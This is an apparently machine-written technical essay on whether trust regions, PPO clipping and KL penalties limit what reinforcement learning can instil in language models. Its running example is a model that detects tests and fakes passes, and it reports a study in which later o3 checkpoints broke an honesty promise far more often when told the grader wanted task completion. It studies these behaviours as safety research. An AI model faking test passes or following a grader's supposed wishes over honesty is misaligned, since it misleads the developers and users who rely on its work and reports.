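# Trust regions, PPO clipping and KL penalties as limits on what reinforcement learning can install

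## The three limits and the claim made about them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a much longer stage of training on text, and they usually limit how far it can change the model. Three standard restrictions are trust regions, the clipping rule in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Engineers adopted them to keep training stable and to stop models from producing nonsense. Some writers on AI safety also conclude that RL under these restrictions can give a model only weak goals, or can give it goals only slowly.

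### A language model as a policy

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates a response by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating the process. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Pretraining first sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue text in many voices and has tendencies that nobody chose individually. Developers then usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, before starting RL.

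In RL, a policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains how a language model fits this definition. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. The reward usually arrives once, when the response is complete. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's preferences between responses. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer.

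### How reward enters the update

The methods at issue all build on the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to one line:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. A is a single number that measures how good the outcome was. The update moves the parameters in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative.

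The number A is the advantage, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) defines as the expected return after taking action a in situation s, minus the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. For language models, it can be estimated with little compute as the difference between a sampled response's score and the model's average score on that prompt. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, so training makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular relative of PPO, calculates advantages this way but also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

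The model generates a response, the scorer assigns it a number, and that number scales a gradient. The gradient changes the parameters that affect the probabilities of the response's tokens. The model never receives the reward as input in this procedure. The update can strengthen a tendency that helped produce the response or one that merely accompanied it.

A model may therefore earn a lot of reward without representing reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes this point with the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right. Running right had led to the coin throughout training, so both behaviors earned the same reward. Pretrained language models do have the concept of reward, because people write about it, and an update could reinforce a policy that tracks what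 its scorer rewards. Experiments are needed to tell whether this happens in a given run.

The update also works only on responses that the model has produced. Clay and colleagues showed the effect of this by rewarding models only for a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation made no progress for some 40 steps and then learned it, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. However, they report that RL can teach behaviour that the starting model had almost no chance of showing if the reward is sufficiently dense and correct, for instance if it gives partial credit for text that resembles the target.

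Clay and colleagues also describe RL on language models as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution, and they attribute this to the KL penalty. Their own experiment suggests a second cause. A trained model may resemble its starting point because a limit kept it close or because it never produced any other behavior for training to reinforce, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that a limit was responsible.

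### Two fixed points: the old policy and the reference model

A limit on change needs something to measure change from, and training runs use two different models for this.

The old policy is the copy of the model that generated the current batch of responses. Training may take several gradient steps on one batch, which move the model's parameters away from those of the old policy. The updated model then becomes the old policy for the next batch. In the PPO pseudocode in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), this replacement is the last line of every iteration.

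The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from just before RL, used only to compute the probability of the responses that the policy now generates. Since RL usually follows supervised fine-tuning, the reference is in most cases a fine-tuned model, not the original pretrained one. Staying close to the reference therefore keeps the policy close to pretrained tendencies only to the extent that fine-tuning left them unchanged.

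### KL divergence, with numbers

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes. Draw an outcome from P, take the logarithm of its probability under P, subtract the logarithm of its probability under Q, and average over many draws:

KL(P ‖ Q) = average, over x drawn from P, of [log P(x) − log Q(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

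Take a coding prompt with two possible outcomes. The reference model writes an honest solution 99% of the time, and 1% of the time it writes code that detects the tests and fakes a pass. After some RL the trained model does each half the time. Then

KL(trained ‖ reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

KL(reference ‖ trained) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

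The two figures differ because each averages over a different model's behaviour, and the gap can be much larger. If the trained model stops cheating entirely, KL(trained ‖ reference) is only 0.01 nats, but KL(reference ‖ trained) is infinite because the reference still cheats sometimes. If the trained model cheats every time, KL(trained ‖ reference) is 4.6 nats.

KL penalties on language models use the direction of KL divergence that draws samples from the trained model. Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that this direction penalizes the policy for placing probability where the reference would not. Dropping a rare behavior adds almost no penalty. The 2015 trust-region constraint uses the opposite direction, which draws samples from the old policy.

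KL figures also depend on whether the researcher measures divergence per token or per response. Divergence adds up along a response, so a model can look very close at an average of 0.01 nats per token but rather distant at the equivalent 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

### The limits side by side

A trust region caps the average KL divergence between the old policy and the updated one. PPO clipping stops rewarding updates that move the probability ratio beyond a set range around 1. This ratio is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. A KL penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model.

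| Limit | Measures distance from | On which data | Restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Old policy | Situations that the old policy met in the current batch, averaged | One update |
| PPO clipping | Old policy | Sampled tokens in the current batch, one by one | One update |
| KL penalty | Reference model | Responses that the current policy writes to training prompts | The total, by charging for it |

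Even when each update is limited, many updates can add up to a very large change. If a rule lets a token's probability grow by at most 20% per update, a token that starts at 1% can pass 95% after 25 updates without breaking the rule. Of the three limits, only the KL penalty measures change from the model at the start of training. It discourages that change but doesn't cap it, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

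All three limits are also computed on training data, so none of them measures how a model behaves on kinds of prompts it meets only after release. Rare training prompts have little effect on the average. If a model's behavior reverses completely on one training prompt in a thousand, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats on those prompts, the average rises by less than 0.005 nats.

### The claim in two versions

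The claim is that pretraining gives a model dispositions derived from human writing, and that the three limits keep RL from moving the model far from them. Any goal that reward creates would therefore be weak compared with those dispositions, or would form gradually. This argument relies on two assumptions that are not true by definition: that the limits restrict total change, and that models with similar output probabilities have similar dispositions.

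"Weak" and "gradual" are separate predictions. A goal is weaker if training ends with less of it, and more gradual if it takes more updates to reach a given strength, whatever its final strength. For example, a run without limits might bring a model to cheat on flawed tests in 80% of cases after 200 updates. A limit that holds the rate at 30%, however long the run continues, makes the tendency weaker. If the rate still reaches 80% but takes 2,000 updates, the limit has only made the tendency more gradual. The two limited runs may be impossible to tell apart if both are stopped early enough, which is one reason a short experiment can mislead.

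Slower formation gives developers more checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) at which they can notice a problem if they look. Slowness by itself doesn't benefit someone who uses the finished model.

### What would count as a disposition or a goal

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones that did not occur in training. A single response is poor evidence of a disposition, and so is a model's description of itself. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) warns that the dispositions a model reports on a questionnaire may not carry over into what it does, so it builds its tests around behaviour as well.

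Researchers disagree about whether models have stable dispositions. *EigenBench* (2025) reports a test of five models, each run under five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for the other 21%, which suggests a real but modest tendency that survives a change of instructions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which covers dozens of models, is more sceptical. One problem is that a tendency to give one kind of answer, whatever the question, can look like a trait. The most reliable evidence of a disposition is behaviour that persists when the wording, the setting and the order of the options all change.

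A goal is, more narrowly, a disposition to bring about some outcome by whatever route the situation offers. MacDermott and colleagues have tried to define this exactly. In their definition, quoted in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), a system's behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the system optimises a given utility function. For example, assuming that a mouse is seeking cheese predicts its behaviour well if it keeps turning towards the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

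Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a measure can be objective. The same turns in the maze fit the goal of eating this cheese, any cheese, or any food, and the observer has to decide which goals to test. That is a serious problem for identifying a single model's goal, but a smaller one for judging whether one model pursues a specified outcome more than another does on the same test.

A good test separates the outcome from the things that usually accompany it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as expected if the goal square guided its moves. But when they placed a key on the grid with no door to open, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. They also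 trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the agent's and the goal's positions. Probe evidence helps when behaviour is ambiguous, since a model can have the goal but lack the skill to reach it.

An installed goal is one that training created or strengthened. For a reward-driven goal, the cause must be reward, so identifying one requires comparing the model before and after RL, or at two points during it. Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from an RL run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set stated that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set stated the reverse. They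 then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The early checkpoint broke the promise in 40% of cases after the first set of documents and in 24% after the second. The late checkpoint broke it in 87% and 9%. The gap, which measures how far conduct follows the grader's supposed wishes, grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same tendency also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the change varied by test. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a given kind of input, not as a fixed trait.

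The comparison follows one run over time, so it can show a goal-like tendency growing under RL but not how a tighter or looser limit would have changed it. Testing that would require runs that differ only in the limit. Comparing them after equal numbers of updates would help show whether a tighter limit makes the tendency form more gradually, and comparing them once further training no longer changes the result would help show whether it ends up weaker.

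## Trust regions: a limit on each update

A trust region addresses a data problem in RL. The updated policy has to be learned from responses that the old policy generated, because generating new ones after every gradient step would take a lot of compute.

### What an old batch can reveal

An algorithm can use the old policy's responses to estimate how well the updated policy would score. It multiplies each response's reward by that response's probability under the updated policy, divides by its probability under the old policy, and averages the results. This estimate, called importance sampling, is right on average but becomes unreliable as the two policies become more different.

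On the coding prompt from the previous section, the old policy cheats 1% of the time. If we use its responses to estimate how an updated policy that cheats half the time would score, each cheat gets a weight of 50. A batch of 100 old responses contains about one cheat, so half of the estimate depends on a single response. About 37% of such batches contain no cheat, and the estimate then leaves out half of what the updated policy does.

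*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes roughly exp(KL(new ‖ old)) samples, so the number needed grows exponentially with the divergence. If the policies differ by 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 1 nat, and about three samples are enough. A 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats and needs about 22,000.

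The rule is rougher for short, all-or-nothing choices. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact theorem, in which exp(KL + t) samples give an accurate estimate if t is large and the log-ratio rarely exceeds its average by more than t/2. In the cheating example, the KL divergence is 1.61 nats, which suggests five samples. But the log-ratio is 3.9 for every cheat, far above the average, so the condition holds only with about 500 samples or more.

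### The surrogate objective and its error

A second difficulty is that the updated policy encounters different situations from the old one. If an update changes how a language model begins its answers, the model will soon be continuing text that appears nowhere in the batch.

Schulman and colleagues dealt with this in their 2015 paper on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, and ρ(s) for how often a policy visits situation s. An exact identity relates the two policies:

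J(new) = J(old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

The algorithm cannot evaluate this, because it has no samples of the situations that the new policy visits. TRPO therefore replaces ρ_new with ρ_old, which gives the surrogate objective:

L(new) = J(old) + Σₛ ρ_old(s) Σₐ new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

When the new policy equals the old one, L and J have the same value and the same gradient. A sufficiently small step that raises L therefore also raises J, though this alone doesn't tell us how small the step must be. The paper's main theorem answers that question:

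J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × maxₛ KL(old ‖ new), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the proof, both policies run with the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α in every situation. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first action on which they disagree, so an error takes at least two disagreements. The size of the error therefore grows with α², which is far less than α for small changes. The square of the total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences between two sets of probabilities) is never more than the KL divergence, so the KL term can replace α² in the bound.

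If the new policy is the same as the old one, the right-hand side of the bound equals J(old). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must therefore have a higher expected reward than the old policy. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never lowers the policy's expected reward.

However, C is very large. When γ = 0.99, it is about 39,600 times ε. If the largest advantage is 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats in a single situation therefore subtracts 396 from the bound. Schulman and colleagues conclude that this penalty would lead to "prohibitively small steps".

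### The algorithm that TRPO runs

TRPO solves a looser problem:

maximise L(new), subject to: the average of KL(old ‖ new) over situations the old policy visited ≤ δ

The designer now picks the limit δ directly, and the limit applies to the average situation instead of the worst one. Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 throughout, for 200 updates on simulated robots and 500 on Atari games. One update goes as follows:

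1. The old policy generates a batch, and the algorithm estimates how good each action was.
2. The algorithm computes g, the gradient of the surrogate objective.
3. It works out how sensitive the policy is to each change in the parameters. Close to the old policy, the KL divergence caused by a parameter change Δ is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Solving Fs = g gives the direction s, called the natural gradient, which gains the most on the surrogate for a given amount of KL divergence. The algorithm solves the equation approximately, in about ten rounds of a method that never writes out F in full.
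4. It sets the length of the step to √(2δ / sᵀFs), which would use up the KL budget exactly if the approximation were perfect.
5. It checks the actual KL divergence and the actual surrogate, and keeps shortening the step until the divergence is within δ and the surrogate has improved. Without this line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

Suppose one parameter, the log-odds of cheating, controls the policy in our coding example. At a 1% cheating rate, F is 0.0099, so step 4 gives a length of 1.42, which would raise the rate to 4.0%. The actual divergence of that step is 0.017 nats, which exceeds the budget, so the line search shortens it. The highest rate within the budget is about 3.1%, so a single update can triple the rate of a rare behaviour.

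TRPO lost its strict guarantee when it switched from limiting the maximum divergence to limiting the average. The two versions performed similarly at balancing a pole on a cart, the one task where it was also feasible to enforce the maximum. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later derived a bound that uses the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a bound of this kind to prove a weaker guarantee, that a trust-region step like TRPO's can reduce expected reward only by a limited amount, which depends on δ.

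### The bound for language models

The 2015 bound is still in use: *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) builds on it, for instance. But developers usually train language models without discounting, and when γ = 1 the constant C is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of at most T tokens:

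J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′(new) − 2ξT(T − 1) × (maximum total variation distance)²

L′ is the improvement that the surrogate predicts, and ξ is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. The maximum is over all situations that can arise while the model writes a response.

The penalty grows with the square of the response length. Suppose the largest reward is 1 and we want the penalty to stay below 0.01. With 100-token responses, an update may move at most 0.07% of the probability at any token. With 10,000-token responses, which are common in reasoning models, the limit is 0.0007%.

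Qi and colleagues also give a second form, whose penalty is 4ξ times the total variation distance summed along an average response. It avoids the square, but it cannot guarantee an improvement, because the predicted gain L′ is never more than 2ξ times the same sum, so the right-hand side is never positive. It only limits how much an update can hurt, much like the later results for TRPO.

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a response of 4,096 tokens, with a reward of at most 1 and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token. The classical theory allows the surrogate to be wrong by up to 1,677 in this case. Their tighter bounds reduce this to between 4 and 8. They describe their guarantee as the first non-vacuous one for long responses, which seems generous because the error can still be several times the largest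 possible reward.

They also prove that no limit on the average divergence can limit the maximum, which matters more here than the size of the constants. An average budget of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. Changing one decision in that response from 1% to 99% uses only 4.5 nats. A gradient step would probably spread its changes over many tokens, but the constraint would allow a single update to reverse that decision.

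Li and colleagues propose discarding every response that contains even one token over the limit. The theoretical guarantee still requires the limit to hold in every situation the model could reach, including those the batch did not sample. A low rate of discarded responses is evidence that this condition holds but doesn't prove it, while a high rate can show that it fails.

### The limit has to be measured from the old policy

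The practical case for a trust region rests mainly on experiments. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should have reached 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, even with the very small learning rates usual for language models.

Large training systems often generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. Qi and colleagues found that training collapsed again when they measured the trust region from probabilities recomputed by the training software, but remained stable when they used the probabilities that had generated the responses.

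The collapses were traced back to a very small share of updates, at most 0.5%. These updates lowered the probability of a token in a low-scoring response by more than 0.5. Blocking them was enough to stabilise training. Here the trust region was preventing a breakdown in which the model would lose its skills along with any goals it may have.

*Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) makes the related point that constraining updates towards a policy other than the one that generated the data generally breaks the guarantee of improvement. Its method adds a second trust region around another policy and needs a separate proof to keep the guarantee. The TRPO theorem therefore doesn't justify a penalty for departing from the reference model, which generated none of the current batch.

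### TROLL: enforcing the limit token by token

TRPO's calculations are hard to scale to large language models, and most developers use PPO clipping instead. Clipping takes little compute but tracks the divergence between policies poorly. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, estimates that divergence to decide which updates to block. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) goes further and imposes a KL limit on every token.

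At each position in a response, TROLL compares the updated model's probabilities for the next token with those of the old policy. If KL(new ‖ old) is within the limit, it changes nothing. Otherwise it replaces the updated probabilities with the closest set that satisfies the limit, a step called projection. The result is a blend of the two policies:

log projected = (η × log old + log new) / (η + 1) + a constant

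A larger η keeps the result closer to the old policy, and a quick one-dimensional search finds the value that just meets the limit. If the old policy cheats 1% of the time, the updated model cheats 50% of the time, and the limit is 0.05 nats, the projected policy cheats about 5.5% of the time.

TROLL uses the projected probabilities to calculate the update, but projection doesn't change the model, so the model's output may still lie outside the limit. Becker and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the model's output towards the projected version. The model that writes the next batch meets the limit only approximately, although the probabilities used in the calculation meet it exactly.

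TROLL keeps only the tokens that hold 99.999% of the probability, usually 5 to 10 of them. Storing a probability for every token would take far too much memory, because the vocabulary of Qwen3, the main model family in the tests, has roughly 152,000 tokens.

In most comparisons, TROLL did better than clipping, typically by 3 to 10 percentage points on maths and 7 to 18 on code. With GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, final success on the training problems rose from 66.7% to 72.1%. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that measures probability ratios over whole responses, clipping ended at 0% and TROLL at 73.6%. One exception was PPO on a smaller Qwen2.5 model, where clipping finished slightly ahead on the training problems. Becker and colleagues have tested TROLL only on dense models (ones that use all their parameters for every token) with up to 14 billion parameters.

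In one of their side experiments, tightening the KL limit slowed training but did not affect the level of success it converged to. This is what we would expect if a limit on each update makes learning more gradual without weakening the final result. The experiment measured skill at maths, however, so it doesn't settle what would happen to a goal.

### How small steps add up

Two simple cases show how far a policy can travel while every update obeys its limit.

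In the first, the policy draws a number from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, so training can move only the mean. The KL divergence between two such policies is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². With a budget of 0.01 nats, one update can move the mean by at most √0.02 × σ, or about 0.14σ.

After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved 14.1σ. The divergence from the start is 14.1² / 2 ≈ 100 nats, although the 100 budgets add up to only 1 nat. Divergence grows with the square of distance, so N steps in a straight line end N² × 0.01 nats away. If each update goes in an independent random direction, most of the movement cancels out. The squared distance then grows on average in proportion to N, so after 100 updates the policy is on average 1 nat from where it began.

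Real training lies somewhere between these extremes. Policy changes caused by noise in the sampled responses tend to cancel out, while changes toward a behaviour that earns reward in batch after batch accumulate. A limit on each update is therefore least able to contain the behaviours that are rewarded most consistently. In the coding example, if every update uses the full 0.01 nats to make cheating more likely, the cheating rate passes 50% on the tenth update.

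The second case replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Suppose each update maximises expected reward minus λ × KL(new ‖ old). Suppose also that the reward r(y) of each response y never changes, and that the model can represent any set of probabilities exactly. The best update then multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r(y) / λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Repeating this N times gives

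policy after N updates ∝ start(y) × exp(N × r(y) / λ)

A single update with a penalty of β × KL(new ‖ start) would give start(y) × exp(r(y) / β), again rescaled. The two policies are identical when β = λ / N. So a constant penalty at each update has the same effect as a single penalty towards the starting model that weakens as training continues.

If λ is 1 and a faulty grader gives a reward of 1 for cheating and 0 for honest work, each update multiplies the odds of cheating by e, or about 2.7. If the odds start at 1 to 99, the policy cheats 60% of the time after five updates and 99.6% after ten. A single KL penalty towards the starting policy with β = 0.1 would allow exactly the same amount of cheating as the ten updates.

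Value estimates do change during most RL. *Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) analyses updates with this kind of penalty in that setting, where the policy comes to depend on an average of all past estimates. The paper notes that the KL penalty vanishes once the procedure has converged, because successive policies are then the same. The optimal policy is then deterministic, meaning it always takes its preferred action.

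TRPO uses the other direction, KL(old ‖ new), so the exponential formula does not describe it exactly. The formula fits methods that penalise KL(new ‖ old), such as *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), which has its own proof of steady improvement. For small steps the two directions are nearly equal, since both are approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. Under either one, the changes from successive steps can accumulate.

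More importantly, this case assumes exact updates, unlike real training. A real run reinforces only responses that the model produces, and its network cannot adjust every probability independently. A real policy may therefore stop well short of what the formula predicts, but the per-update penalty would not be the cause.

### What the theorem guarantees

In its ideal form, the trust-region theorem guarantees that expected reward does not fall from one update to the next. The practical algorithms guarantee only a limit on how far it can fall, and for long responses that limit is often too loose to be informative.

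These bounds compare each updated policy only with the one before it, not with the starting model. A run can therefore satisfy its trust region at every step and still finish with a policy very different from the model that pretraining and fine-tuning produced.

The theorem also doesn't require a good reward. J is the expected value of whatever reward the scorer gives. If a faulty grader rewards faked test passes, the theorem guarantees that the policy will not get worse at obtaining that reward. Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a reward model fitted to human preferences, an imperfect measure of what people want. DPPO raised the reward model's scores faster than GRPO with clipping did, and to a higher final level.

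## PPO clipping: which changes are held back

PPO changes the objective and then takes ordinary gradient steps, whereas TRPO searches for a step within a KL limit. Changing the objective takes only a few extra lines of code.

### The clipped objective

Write r for a token's probability ratio and A for its advantage. The objective that Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2017 is

L = average over sampled tokens of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

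The clip function leaves the probability ratio r unchanged when it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest end of that range. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests ε = 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

In the maths example from the first section, the right answer had an advantage of 0.75. Suppose a token in that answer has already become 1.3 times as probable as it was under the old policy. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. The minimum is 0.9 and stays there however much further r rises, so this token contributes no gradient.

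Now suppose the same token has become less probable, with r = 0.7. The two terms are 0.525 and 0.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still depends on r, so the gradient pushes the probability back up. For tokens in a wrong answer the pattern is reversed:

| | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
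| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, for instance because of an update to other tokens. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

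### Why ratios leave the range

Clipping removes the incentive for the policy to move further but doesn't pull it back. It also can't restrain the first gradient step on a batch, because every ratio is then 1 and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the size of this step therefore depends on the optimiser and on how steep the objective is. If the step takes a ratio from 1 to 3, the token's own gradient falls to zero and the ratio can stay at 3.

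A token's probability can also keep rising after it is out of range, because all tokens share the model's parameters and gradients from other tokens in the batch can push it further. Wang and colleagues proved that this happens, for a small enough step, whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in the direction that moves the token further out. In a million samples from simulated control tasks, they found that this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which carry part of earlier gradients into later steps, can have the same effect.

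Wang and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.2 and observed probability ratios above 4 on almost every task. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, the maximum ratio consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. The average can stay small because the probability of an initially unlikely action can increase several times over and barely affect it.

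A ratio inside the clipping range doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, because it measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the batch contains only the first. If an update leaves the first at 0.4 and changes the others to 0.599 and 0.001, the ratio on the sampled token is exactly 1, but KL(old ‖ new) is about 1.5 nats. This divergence grows without limit as the third token's new probability approaches zero.

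Wang and colleagues' remedy is to penalize KL divergence once the policy is outside a trust region. This reverses the slope of the objective there, so optimization moves the policy back toward the region. They still think ordinary clipping restrains the policy and keeps training stable, even though it can't enforce a strict bound.

### How much of PPO's success comes from clipping

The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty against the old policy averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. The last average was negative because training with neither did far worse than a random policy on one task.

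Engstrom and colleagues doubted that clipping explained PPO's lead over TRPO. The standard PPO code also contained nine features that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such features, using at least 80 agents for each estimate, and found that these details generally mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms. On a walking task called Walker2d, removing them cut PPO's score from 3,292 to 2,735, while adding them raised TRPO's from 2,791 to 3,050. On the humanoid task, TRPO with the added features scored 1,030, compared with 806 for standard PPO.

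Engstrom and colleagues then switched clipping off and searched again for the best settings. Without clipping, PPO scored 2,867 on Walker2d (compared with 3,292 for standard PPO), 2,371 on a hopping task (compared with 2,513) and 831 on the humanoid (compared with 806). They conclude that PPO without clipping often matches the standard version, which is fair for the hopping and humanoid tasks but overstates the Walker2d result.

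In their experiments, a lower learning rate seems to have taken the place of clipping. The best learning rates for the unclipped policies were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO. Schulman and colleagues had kept the learning rate fixed when they removed clipping, which may be part of the reason their unclipped runs did so much worse.

A newer explanation concerns the value network, a second network that predicts future reward and helps PPO estimate advantages. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, found that PPO with ten passes over each batch kept breaking the ratio limit on the hopping task. With one pass, it stayed within the limit but performed worse. They argue that the extra passes help mainly by making the value network more accurate. A plain policy gradient with more value-network updates matched or beat PPO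 on the standard control tasks.

GRPO has no value network, so this explanation doesn't apply to most reasoning models. The wider conclusion that clipping hardly matters doesn't apply to them either. The policies in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments had two layers of 64 units, whereas a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens thousands of times per response. As the previous section described, Qi and colleagues found that language-model training without any trust region eventually collapsed.

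### One gradient step per batch

Clipping can have an effect only if training takes several gradient steps on the same batch. If training generates a new batch after every step, the updated model becomes the old policy for the new batch, so every ratio is 1 whenever the objective is computed.

Many language-model runs work this way or close to it. Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, note that some implementations of GRPO, including Hugging Face's, make a single pass over the data by default. This turns GRPO back into a plain policy gradient. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, report that other runs usually take a few steps per batch, often around four.

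The mismatch between generation and training software described in the previous section keeps the ratios from starting at exactly 1. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch is largest for improbable tokens, so clipping can block a few updates even on the first step.

When a run takes only one step per batch, the learning rate is the main limit, and it limits how far the parameters move rather than how much the probabilities change. Suppose one step raises the log-odds of a token by 1. A token at 50% rises to 73%, a ratio of 1.46, and a token at one in a million rises to 2.7 in a million, a ratio of 2.72. Both ratios exceed a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but clipping does not prevent either change in such a run.

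The number of steps per batch also limits what a model learns. Chen and colleagues trained on a fixed batch of responses to 1,000 prompts for far longer than usual, using objectives that replace hard clipping with a softer weighting. The model typically needed dozens of steps to learn what it could from the batch, so the usual handful leaves much of the batch unused. But the long runs also caused large shifts in token probabilities, and performance levelled off early. Tightening a KL constraint during these updates only lowered the best performance.

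### Rare tokens and common tokens

A limit on ratios treats rare and common tokens very differently. Qi and colleagues give two examples. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, so clipping removes the gradient long before the change is complete. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.808, which is just inside the usual range, so the whole change can happen without being clipped.

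If we group all other tokens into a single outcome, KL(old ‖ new) is about 0.009 nats for the change to the rare token and 0.18 nats for the change to the common one. Clipping stops the first change but allows the second, which is about 19 times as large by this measure.

In practice, most tokens that lose their gradient are improbable. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, these tokens typically had probabilities below 0.15. Many were numbers, mathematical symbols or words that structure an argument, such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". When Qi and colleagues removed the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned considerably faster.

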